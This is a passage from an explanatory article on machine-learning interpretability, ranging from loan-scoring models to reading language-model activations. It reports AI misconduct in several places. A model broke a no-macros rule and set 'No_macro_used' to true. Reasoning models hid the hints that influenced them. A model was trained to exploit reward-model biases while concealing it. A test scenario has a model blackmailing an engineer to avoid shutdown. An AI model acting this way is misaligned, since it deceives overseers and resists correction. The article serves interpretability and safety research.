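An EBM can represent the loan model exactly only if it includes a term for history and utilization together, because its history curve adds the same amount for everyone with a short history, whatever their utilization. If all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common, the closest formula without the pair term is the one from LIME's equal-weight fit, −7 + 2a + 2b + 3c + 2.5d. It gets every score wrong by exactly 1 point and changes 4 of the 16 decisions. For someone with a short history, high utilization and many inquiries, the score goes from 0.5 to −0.5 and the loan is approved. For someone with a long history and the other three factors, it goes from −0.5 to 0.5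 and the loan is refused.

Adding the pair term fixes this, but the result needs careful reading. Because training fits the curves first, it would keep the formula above and put the correction in the heat map:

| | Low utilization | High utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | +1 | −1 |
| Short history | −1 | +1 |

The refused applicant gets −7 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, as before. On the history curve, a short history counts 2 points against every applicant, but the heat map cancels those points for applicants with low utilization. A developer who looked only at the history curve would wrongly conclude that a short history counts against everybody.

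The plots can be much messier with real data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms EBMs learn are often so irregular that nobody can interpret them or check them against knowledge of the field. Koike's alternative forces every pair term into a simple hump shape, and its accuracy on six datasets approached that of the more flexible models. EBMs can also include three-way terms, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that their global explanations do not display them. Developers can still edit the parts of a model they dislike. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate model first, then letting experts remove or add terms, which may reduce accuracy.

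### Should high-stakes decisions use readable models?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should not use opaque models with post-hoc explanations for decisions about parole, medical treatment or credit. An explanation cannot match such a model on every input, because people could then use the explanation instead of the model. Even an explanation that matches the model's predictions may describe a different computation. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica fitted its own formula to the scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin points out that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

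Readable models also make mistakes easier to catch. COMPAS, which predicts rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of entries, most forms will contain an error. Rudin reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest about as well.

The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong, because it applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, and many have narrower aims. "With low utilization, this applicant's score would have been −0.5" is true of the loan model and isn't meant to replace it. But a reader given only such statements may not know which important ones are missing. With the formula, they could work them all out.

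For tables with meaningful columns, Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate. Rudin cites a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by reading its models and correcting the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also describes additive models as competitive on tables, especially small ones, but less accurate when the outcome depends mostly on interactions among many features.

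*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of the accuracy lost by using an EBM. It tested 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. After tuning, and with several versions of each model combined, EBMs scored 1,292 and LightGBM, a popular tree ensemble, scored 1,532, so LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets. But the best model for each dataset had, on average, 14.4% less error than the EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM, which implies that the EBM makes only roughly 7% more error than LightGBM. With default settings, the two had almost the same rating (1,202 and 1,206), so a team that does not tune its models may lose very little accuracy by choosing an EBM. Linear models, which are even easier to read, were far behind at 919.

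The gap to the best available model has probably grown since. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that two newer models, LimiX-2-1016 and Kumo-Tabular, now lead TabArena's classification ranking. Its ratings appear to use a different zero point from the 2025 figures, so the two sets can't be compared directly.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is less help on this question because it compared 16 interpretable methods only with one another, on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at classification, which includes predicting loan default, so a lender would have to try several. The paper also cites *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) as strong evidence against a trade-off.

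For a table of loan applicants, it makes sense to train both an EBM and a tree ensemble, compare their error on the lender's own data, and then decide whether the difference justifies using a model that nobody can read. If the EBM's error is 7% higher, that could matter to a bank with millions of loans, but the bank could gain more from spotting a faulty column.

### Language models trained to be interpretable

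Nobody can write a language model as a sum of curves, but part of one can be made readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Most language models pass their final activations to an output layer, which scores each possible token (a word or part of a word). Steerling first rewrites those activations, h, as a sum:

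h = k + u + ε

The term k combines named concepts, such as a topic or a tone, u combines unnamed concepts that the model learned during training, and ε is the remainder. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so every token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from individual concepts and the remainder. To get the names, the team had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into about 33,700 concepts, and trained another model to label the whole training corpus. The exact breakdown applies only to the output layer. It does not explain why the layers below activated a concept, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that it does.

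Steerling also uses integrated gradients to score the words in its prompt. It was trained to fill in masked tokens, so it treats a mask as missing information, which makes a mask a better reference than a row of zeros. However, the path from the mask to the real word still passes through blends of the two, which never occur in training.

Most of the tests concerned the concepts. In one, people saw only the words most strongly associated with a concept and rated how well possible names fitted them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and at most 2.72 for decoys. This is good evidence that the names suit the words, though the test covered only 34 concepts. In an earlier round with 100 concepts, participants found 17% of the word lists incoherent.

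Another test found that 87.6% of the output went through the concepts before the model was trained to follow instructions, and 89.3% afterwards. These figures include both named and unnamed concepts, so a developer cannot tell from them how much of an output has a readable explanation. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts also increased during that training, which makes the division between them less clear.

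Madsen and colleagues also tested the concepts by strengthening them directly. If a concept does what its name suggests, strengthening it should make the model write about that subject. At first, some of the rarer concepts never activated, however much the team strengthened them. The team then trained the model to respond to these interventions, and the average presence of the chosen concept in its text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2. That is useful for controlling the model, but it is weaker evidence about what the concepts do in ordinary use, because the model had been trained to respond to the interventions. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics covers the scores for words in the prompt.

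Steerling scored lower than open models of similar size. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six such models released from 2023 to early 2025. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five such models. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so part of the gap comes from Steerling's shorter training. In a fairer comparison, the team trained small models with and without the concept module. The module had only a small effect on how performance improves with computing power, and there was no sign that the penalty grows. Removing ε would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but the team kept it because the model became noticeably less capable without it.

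### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the better choice when somebody wants to know what would have changed a decision. It works for readable and opaque models alike. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed finding one by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the altered one, f is the model and d measures the size of the change. The first term penalizes outputs far from the desired result, and the second penalizes large changes to the input. The search raises λ until the decision flips. Later methods also penalize unrealistic inputs, because the search might otherwise produce a 25-year-old with a 30-year credit history.

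The loan model has so few possible inputs that we can check them all. Starting from the applicant's score of 3.5, the most useful results are:

| Factors removed | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| High utilization (b) | −0.5 | Accept |
| Short history (a) | −0.5 | Accept |
| Delinquency (c) | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Many inquiries (d) | 1 | Refuse |
| Delinquency and many inquiries | −2 | Accept |

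Delinquency has the largest Shapley value, but removing it alone does not get the loan approved. Removing utilization does, even though its Shapley value is only 2. Both results are correct because utilization's Shapley value includes only half of its joint effect with history, while removing utilization removes the whole joint effect.

Three valid answers here contain no unnecessary change: removing a, removing b, or removing c and d together. If the distance d(x, x′) just counts the changes, a and b tie, and a tool that returns one answer will pick between them arbitrarily. Asking for several answers is safer. The open-source library DiCE, for example, searches for a varied set.

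Some of the answers are useless to the applicant. Nobody can undo a late payment, and the only way to lengthen a credit history is to wait. Developers can tell the search to leave such features alone, or to move them in one direction only, and the advice that remains is to pay down the cards. A developer looking for data errors should lift these restrictions, because "a longer history would have changed the decision" is a good reason to check whether the credit bureau left out an old account. (Which reasons the lender should disclose is a separate legal question.)

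Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by changing the input and looking at the decision. Verifying that no smaller change would have worked is harder, since that takes an exhaustive search. Knowing whether the advice will hold when the applicant returns in six months is harder still. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which changes that reversed one model's decision failed on another, equally valid model. If retraining moves the loan model's constant from −6 to −5.4, an applicant who has paid down the cards will score 0.1 and be refused again. The search could require a safety margin, such as a score of −1 or lower, but the applicant would then have to wait for the inquiries to drop off the record as well as pay down the cards.

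### Summaries of the whole model

Permutation importance shows which columns a model's accuracy depends on. The developer measures the error on data the model has not seen, shuffles one column so that each person gets somebody else's value, and measures the error again. The increase in error is that column's importance. Averaging over several shuffles reduces noise.

Correlated columns can all look unimportant because the model's weight is divided among them. In the previous section's example, the delinquency record is duplicated, and one applicant in five is delinquent. Suppose training split the weight of 3 evenly, with 1.5 on each copy. Shuffling a column changes its value for 32% of people. If one column had all the weight, shuffling it would give a mean squared change in the score of 0.32 × 3² = 2.88. With the weight split, shuffling either column gives only 0.32 × 1.5² = 0.72. Each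 column now has a quarter of the importance, although the model relies on delinquency just as much. Shuffling the two columns together gives 2.88 again and avoids creating people whose two records disagree.

Partial dependence shows how a model's average output varies with a feature. The developer sets the feature to one value for everybody in the data, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve. If half of the loan applicants have high utilization, independently of their history, changing everyone's history from long to short raises the average score by 2, but half of the scores rise by 4 and the rest don't change. Drawing a separate line for each applicant shows this difference.

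Correlation between features causes a worse error. Suppose half of the applicants have only a short history and the other half have only high utilization. Nobody has both, so the 4 points never apply. The partial dependence of history is still 2, because the procedure gives a short history to the people with high utilization and averages in a combination that no applicant has.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) is meant to avoid this by making only small changes. The developer divides the feature's range into narrow intervals. For the people whose real value lies in an interval, the tool moves the value from the bottom of the interval to the top and averages the change in output. It then adds up these averages from left to right. Suppose a model adds 4 points when utilization is above 80% this month but was below 20% last month. Suppose also that nobody's utilization ever jumps like that. If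 a quarter of applicants were below 20% last month, the partial dependence curve rises by 1 point at 80%. The ALE curve stays flat there, because nobody near 80% this month was below 20% last month. ALE doesn't help with the loan model, because a yes-or-no factor has only one interval and everyone is in it.

ALE curves can also mislead when features are correlated, because they join slopes from different people. Suppose a model's score is 4 × u × v, where u and v are this month's and last month's utilization, from 0 to 1, and are nearly always equal. The slope for u is 4v, which is about 4u for the people in each interval, so the ALE curve is 2u² and gets steeper as u rises. But last month's figure is fixed for any given person, so that person's own line is straight, with a slope of 0.4 if v is 0.1 and 3.6 if v is 0.9, and nobody's score would follow the ALE curve. ALE is still the better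 default when features are correlated, as long as readers take it as a description of the population. Partial dependence is simpler to explain and works well when features are close to independent.

Each of these summaries describes one trained model. Madsen and colleagues cite research showing that another model can predict equally well but have quite different feature importances. For example, a lender might be deciding whether to keep paying for a second credit bureau's records when the first bureau's column holds the same information. If training happened to put all the weight on the second bureau's column, its permutation importance would be 2.88 and the first bureau's would be 0. Before renewing the contract, the lender should retrain the model without the second bureau's column. In this case, the retrained model would predict just as well.

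## Explaining what a language model did

The loan model returns one score per applicant, so it is clear what an explanation has to account for. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token's probability can depend on everything earlier in the text. Shapley values or integrated gradients can score how much each prompt token contributed to the probability of any one output token. For a 200-token prompt and a 500-token answer, that makes 100,000 scores, many of them about why a comma or a bracket came next.

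Adding up the scores over the whole answer shortens the list but hardly makes it more useful. Suppose a model summarizes a contract and gets the notice period wrong. The word "summarize" will probably score highest, because almost everything in the answer depends on it, but the developer wants to know about one number in the third paragraph. Words also interact far more often than the inputs to the loan model do. For example, deleting "not" can reverse an instruction, but "not" has no effect without the words around it.

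The problem is worse for agents, which are models that repeatedly run a command, read the result, and choose the next command. By the fortieth step, most of the model's input is its own earlier output and the results of its commands. If the agent deletes the wrong folder at step 40 because it misread a file listing at step 12, scores for the words of the user's request cannot reveal the cause. Scoring the whole record might single out the listing, but the developer still wouldn't know how the agent misread it.

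### Scoring the parts of a prompt

One remedy is to score larger pieces of the prompt. In December 2025, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, introduced FeatureSHAP, a tool for models that write or summarize code. It works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into segments. For a written request, a second language model does the cutting, and the tool verifies that the segments joined together reproduce the request exactly. For source code, a parser cuts at the function's header and at each top-level statement.
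2. Delete some of the segments and run the model on the rest.
3. Compare the new output with the original on a scale from 0 to 1. For code, the comparison covers wording, syntax and the flow of data. For prose, it covers meaning.
4. Repeat this for many combinations of segments, compute Shapley values from the similarities, and scale them to add up to 1.

Grouping 200 tokens into 8 segments cuts the number of combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. The tool only has to send prompts and read outputs, so it also works on proprietary models.

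Using similarity as the value function can produce misleading scores. If a prompt states the same requirement twice, each copy gets half the credit, although deleting either one changes nothing. Similarity also measures how much the code changed, not whether it still works. A requirement that makes the model write "<=" instead of "<" would get a very low score because it changes only one character, even though it may decide whether the program is correct. A low score can also mean that the model ignored the requirement, or that it would have done the same thing without being told. The developer has to read the code to find out which.

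To test FeatureSHAP's scores, Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar, into prompts. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed identical, so the inserted sentence should have scored about 0. Across four models and two tasks, FeatureSHAP gave it an average score between 0.010 and 0.049, while random scoring gave it between 0.161 and 0.194. In a harder version, the inserted text came from another prompt in the same dataset, and FeatureSHAP's averages were 0.009 to 0.035.

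The harder test also compared FeatureSHAP with GPT-5-mini, which read the prompt and the output and estimated how much each segment had mattered, without running the model on any altered prompt. GPT-5-mini's averages of 0.014 to 0.031 were about as good as FeatureSHAP's and were better in three of the eight comparisons, although FeatureSHAP more often gave a score of exactly 0. A method can therefore do well on this test by spotting text that looks out of place, without measuring anything about the model. The filter also excludes every case where an irrelevant sentence changed the output, which are the cases a developer would most want to catch.

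Vitale and colleagues then surveyed 37 people from their academic network, about 70% of them doctoral or master's students and 19% from industry. Each person rated six explanations, and the median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. But for faithfulness, participants judged whether the most highlighted parts were also the most important ones, so their answers measure only plausibility. They also didn't rate random highlighting for comparison. One participant worried that they might accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook the other requirements.

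The scores are still a decent way for a developer with a long prompt to decide what to test first. Deleting or rewording the highest-scoring segment and rerunning the model takes a minute and directly tests that segment's effect on the output.

### The model's own account

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers get this text at no extra cost, it covers every step of an agent's work, and anyone can read it. It can also be part of the computation that produces the answer, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. An explanation that the developer requests afterwards is weaker evidence because it cannot have contributed to the answer.

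Statements about what an agent did are much easier to check than statements about why, because logs don't record reasons the way they record actions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway, in a script that also set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Anyone who reads the script can see that the variable's value is wrong.

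Researchers get around this by planting the reason themselves. They add a misleading hint to a question, for example that a professor believes the answer is C, and run the model with and without it. If the answer switches to C, the hint influenced it, and they can check whether the model's text mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download:

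| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would miss the hint in about two-thirds of these cases, and someone who also read the reasoning would miss it in about one in eight. The second figure is probably too low, because the count relies on keywords. A line such as "the professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" would count as a mention even if the model then went along with the professor.

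The gap varies a lot between models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93.0% of the time and never in its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. In every model family, hints that applied social pressure led to less faithful accounts than hints that involved breaking a rule. *Lie to Me* also cites earlier work in which reasoning models didn't mention the hint's influence even in their reasoning, so high mention rates may not carry over to other models or hints.

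A developer should therefore save the reasoning along with the answers, and treat any influence mentioned in it as a lead. If the reasoning doesn't mention an influence, that is much weaker evidence that there was none. The best way to check a suspected influence is to remove it and run the model again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. Comparing the two sets of runs shows the formula's influence without relying on the model's account, although the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

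But somebody has to suspect the formula first. When an agent's record contains hundreds of documents and tool results, there may be no obvious candidates, and looking inside the model is one way to find some.

### Internal features

A network's activations are hard to read directly. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, represents each token with 768 numbers at each layer, and researchers often found that a single number responded to unrelated things. In the best-known example, one number in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than numbers stores several concepts in the same numbers.

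Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites an activation, h, as a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is 0, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)  ĥ = W₂z + b₂

In a common version, training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ. The first term rewards rebuilding h accurately, and the second pushes entries of z towards 0. Each entry is an internal feature, unlike the input features in earlier sections. To name a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and looks for what they have in common.

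That procedure shows when an internal feature is active but not what it does. A feature that is active in letters refusing a loan might represent refusals, or only formal letters. To distinguish these, the developer can predict how changing the feature should affect the output, then set it to 0 or increase it, rebuild the activation, put it back into the model and let the model continue. The comparison run should use the rebuilt activation without the change, because rebuilding is imperfect and can alter the output on its own. If increasing a feature named "refusal" makes the model write formal acceptances, the name was wrong.

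An attribution graph extends this to a chain of features. Its nodes are internal features, and its arrows are gradient-based estimates of how much each feature contributed to later ones and finally to one specific output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to study how Opus 4.6 answered an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they had a stronger effect on the final answer than the "ends in 92" feature that was active on the tool's output. So the model seems to have computed the answer before it called the tool.

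A graph like this covers only one output. Its arrows, like gradients in general, describe only the effect of small changes. The graph also leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe those gaps as unpredictable.

The autoencoder may also be unnecessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most individual neurons can be understood directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested this on open-weight models. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons come with the model, so they are an easy first option for a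 developer who has no labels. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) makes a similar case for simple tools, citing work at Anthropic where basic steering was more effective than complex methods.

### Can SHAP pick out the internal features that matter?

Changing tens of thousands of internal features one by one is slow. Ranking them with an ordinary attribution method and intervening only on the top few would be faster. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this approach in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using GPT-2 Small, film reviews and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features.

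The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from GPT-2's internal features whether a review is positive. They then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction. To test the scores, they increased each of 116 commonly active features inside GPT-2 and measured how far its next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these measured effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The importance correlations compare only the size of the effects, while the direction correlations also include their sign.

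| Score | Correlation with importance | Correlation with direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural probe | 0.279 | −0.157 (not significant) |
| Integrated gradients, small neural probe | 0.278 | −0.046 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.256 means SHAP's ranking accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the measured ranking (0.256² ≈ 0.07). A shortlist based on SHAP's ranking would beat a random one but miss many of the features with large effects. SHAP was no use for determining direction, while the probe's own weights, which require no attribution method, did moderately well.

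Averaging probably explains part of this. With a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value in one review is w(x − x̄), where w is the probe's weight for that feature, x is the feature's activation in that review and x̄ is its average activation. Over many reviews, x − x̄ averages about 0, so the mean SHAP value shows very little about whether the feature pushes towards positive or negative, whereas the sign of w still shows this. Consistent with this, SHAP values for individual reviews indicated direction better than averaged ones did, though still weakly.

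A more basic problem with the set-up is that SHAP explained the probe rather than GPT-2. The probe can use a feature that accompanies positive reviews but has no effect on what GPT-2 writes next. All the attribution methods share that limitation, which may be why they agreed with one another much better (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. A developer who got similar rankings from three of these methods would still have learned very little about GPT-2.

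The measured effects are an imperfect standard too. Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences to shift their sentiment in a known direction. The model's preference between the two words moved that way in 77% of cases when they deleted a sentiment word and 70% when they added a sentiment clause. Even perfect attribution scores would not have reached a correlation of 1 against a measure this noisy. On the same sentences, attribution identified the features that changed fairly well after an addition, ranking a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. After a deletion it did so only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. These results come from one small, old model and one simple task, so the exact numbers may not transfer, but developers should not assume that SHAP works better on larger models until somebody has tested it.

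### Turning activations into sentences

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of features that somebody still has to name and piece together. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, returns a few sentences. Training one goes like this:

1. Take an activation, h, from a middle or late layer of the target model at one token.
2. Give h to the verbalizer, a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of the activation and contains h in place of one token's usual numbers. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets.
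3. Give only those snippets to the reconstructor, another copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from. It outputs a guess, ĥ.
4. Compute the error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Train both copies on that error. The reconstructor learns by regression to guess closer to h. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

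Starting from plain copies didn't work, because the verbalizer had never received an activation as input and wrote nonsense. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had instructed to focus on what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". The finished NLAs still write in the style of those summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training on the summaries first adds unknown biases.

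The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If the average error is 0.15 and the average squared distance is 0.5, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give 0. The NLAs started at about 0.3 to 0.4 and finished at 0.6 to 0.8.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This made the team suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. These are strong evidence for the explanation because they exist independently of the tool, and the team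 probably wouldn't have looked for them without the descriptions.

Editing a description provides a more general check. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed rabbit to mouse and "habit" to "house" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" instead. This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

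The rhyme test is weak evidence that the original description was right, because pushing the model towards the word "mouse" might produce mice whatever that description had captured. The odd-number case avoids this problem. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description without mentioning odd numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random push of the same kind. This is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

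### The hidden-objective test

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because the paper listed a bias toward chocolate. Anthropic had earlier asked four teams of people to find the hidden objective in a similar model.

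This time the investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if its report established that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the training data, which Anthropic's researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the target for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found NLA descriptions of this behaviour as a known reward-model bias. NLAs also raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the reward-model bias that explained it.

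When agents had only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they found the answer with a simple search and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found. NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models at all, so a developer who picked that layer might have concluded that there was no secret. Another Claude model graded the reports, using a rubric that the team had extended to credit evidence from a model's internals. The extension was reasonable because the old rubric undervalued reports that used such evidence, but it favours agents that have tools for reading internals.

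### Why a well-rebuilt activation can come with false sentences

The descriptions contain invented details at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training even as rebuilding improves. For example, an NLA's description of activations from a text about Korean historical records included a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that did not appear in the text.

This is less surprising given that training measures the error of the whole description and never checks individual sentences. If a description names a Korean source that isn't in the text, the name still indicates that the text is about Korean history, which helps the reconstructor bring ĥ closer to h. A sentence that contributes nothing may remain because it adds little error. When the fraction of variance explained is 0.7, the description fails to convey the other 30%, which could include what the developer cares about.

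Two copies of the same model could also develop a private code, in which words carry information that a person wouldn't find in them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. However, the verbalizer is a full language model, so it could still infer something plausible that the activation did not contain.

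To test whether the reconstructor could serve as a fact-checker, the team deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim. Two other patterns are more practical. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were true more often than those that appeared once.

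These patterns all come from claims about the text, which the team could look up. Nobody can look up whether a model treated a scenario as a test without saying so, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions responded to changes that ought to matter. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of those tokens' descriptions referred to an evaluation. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered the share of transcripts flagged or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried. These results are good grounds for using that share to compare evaluations, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model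 considered a test 20% likely.

### What developers can run today

Which of these tools a developer can use depends mostly on their access to the model. Someone who uses a proprietary model through its public interface can score the parts of a prompt, read whatever reasoning the provider shows, and rerun the model with changes. Sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and NLAs require the model's activations, and therefore its weights.

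For open-weight models, the easiest place to start is Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals. It has an interface for NLAs of popular open models, and Anthropic has released the trained NLAs and the code for training new ones. Neuronpedia also hosts a demonstration of the J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a preliminary result. The lens uses gradients to build one linear map per layer, which reads out the concepts the model represents there. This takes much less compute to run than an NLA, and the code and trained lenses are public. A developer who can choose the model could also consider one with readable concepts built in, such as Steerling.

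| Tool | Access needed | Main cost | Check a developer can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | Prompts and outputs | Up to 2ⁿ model runs for n segments | Delete or reword a segment and rerun |
| Written reasoning | The reasoning text | Reading it | Remove the suspected cause and rerun |
| Sparse autoencoder | Weights | Training the autoencoder, unless one exists | Change the feature and compare the output with a prediction |
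| NLA | Weights | About 500 generated tokens per activation | Look for the claim at nearby tokens, then test it with another method |

NLAs take a lot of compute to run and to train. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens, and agents' transcripts can be much longer. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took 1.5 days on 16 high-end graphics processors, not counting the preparatory stage. Most developers will want to use an NLA that has already been released and apply it to a few passages that already look suspicious.

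Even Anthropic, which has access to its own models' activations, uses these tools in a supporting role. Lindsey says the interpretability team changed its priorities partly because written reasoning has become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations of real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions, also often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted. Producing a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now uses such tools in production monitors. Lindsey nevertheless says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The NLA's result on one of Anthropic's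 own safety tests, in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, illustrates the risk. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote openly that the scenario looked like a test, but the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a plain reading of the text did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the passage where the model said so.

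## What goes wrong when developers rely on explanations

Anthropic could tell what its NLA had missed because the model had also written its suspicion in plain text. Developers rarely have a second record like that, so they can act on a wrong explanation, or misread a correct one, without finding out. Researchers have studied these mistakes by interviewing developers, watching them work, and planting faults in models to see who finds them.

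### Methods disagree

The easiest problem to notice is two tools giving different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used tools such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They wanted the methods to name the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They didn't mind the raw numbers differing, since 24 of them thought those weren't comparable.

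The team turned these answers into measurements such as feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. For the refused loan applicant, Shapley values rank delinquency and inquiries as the top two features, while LIME with a narrow neighbourhood ranks history and utilization as the top two, so feature agreement at k = 2 is zero. Rank agreement is stricter, counting only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists.

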